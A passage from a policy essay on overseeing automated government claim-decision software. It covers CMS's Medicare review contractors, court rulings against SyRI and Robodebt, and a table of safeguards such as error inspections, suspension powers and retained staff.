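CMS did supervise its contractors. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that between January and March 2026 CMS wrote to four of the six firms about backlogs, missing letters and questionable denials, and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's pay. But CMS designed the programme and wants its savings, so it is poorly placed to decide whether the whole programme should stop.

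Nobody else has stopped the programme either. In May, GAO found that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The Senate then voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee approved a ban on funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that keeps the programme running expires on 11 December 2026, which gives Congress another chance to stop it.

Courts have a better record of stopping systems. In 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, which the Dutch government used to flag possible benefit fraud, because the law behind it did too little to protect privacy. The ruling came about two years after campaigners sued. Robodebt had also run for years by the time it ended in court. Courts are therefore safeguards with a very large T in the earlier calculation.

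Monthly inspections could catch the fault much faster. Suppose 20% of denials were wrong when the agency's staff made them, and 40% are wrong now that software does. An inspector who reviews 200 randomly chosen denials each month would find about 80 mistakes instead of about 40, a difference far too large to be chance. If the inspector had the authority to suspend the system when errors exceeded a limit set in advance, he or she could end the fault in the first or second month.

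Suspension works only if the agency still has people who can decide claims. Michigan cut about a third of its unemployment staff when it installed MiDAS, and new staff take a long time to train. Until the software has passed its first checks, an agency should therefore keep enough experienced staff to take over. It could also switch the system off for a week as a rehearsal, which would show whether the staff can cope and give the inspector a record of using the power before an emergency.

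### Sorting the repairs by what the software decides

How much an agency has to repair before it automates a decision depends on whether it can undo that decision. A mistaken approval usually does the claimant little harm, while a mistaken denial can leave someone hungry or in pain before anyone corrects it.

| Repair | Why it is hard to make after launch | If software only approves claims | If software denies claims or raises debts |
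|---|---|---|---|
| Outside measurement of errors | Nobody can measure the old process any more | Before launch | Before launch |
| Independent power to stop the system | Experienced staff have left | During a small trial | Before launch |
| Savings kept out of the budget | Someone has to replace the money | Before any staff cuts | Before launch |
| Contractors paid for accuracy | Contracts run for years | Before signing | Before signing |
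| Wrongful denials in the agency's score | It isn't especially hard | Can follow | Publish at launch, attach money later |

Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request until its software was ready. As a permanent policy that would defeat the purpose of the reviews, but it meant that Medicare bore the consequences of the unfinished system instead of patients. An agency with a backlog could be more selective and let software approve the simple claims, leaving every refusal to its staff. That would shorten the queue while the slower repairs went ahead. The agency would also need to check this arrangement, because staff may come to treat every claim that the software hasn't approved as suspect.

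Approvals can also be hard to undo. Overwhelmed unemployment offices approved many false claims during the pandemic, and GAO estimated the fraud at $100 billion to $135 billion. Criminals who find a weakness in software can exploit it thousands of times before anyone notices. An agency that automates approvals first should therefore limit them at first to small payments to people whose identity and income it can confirm from records it already holds.
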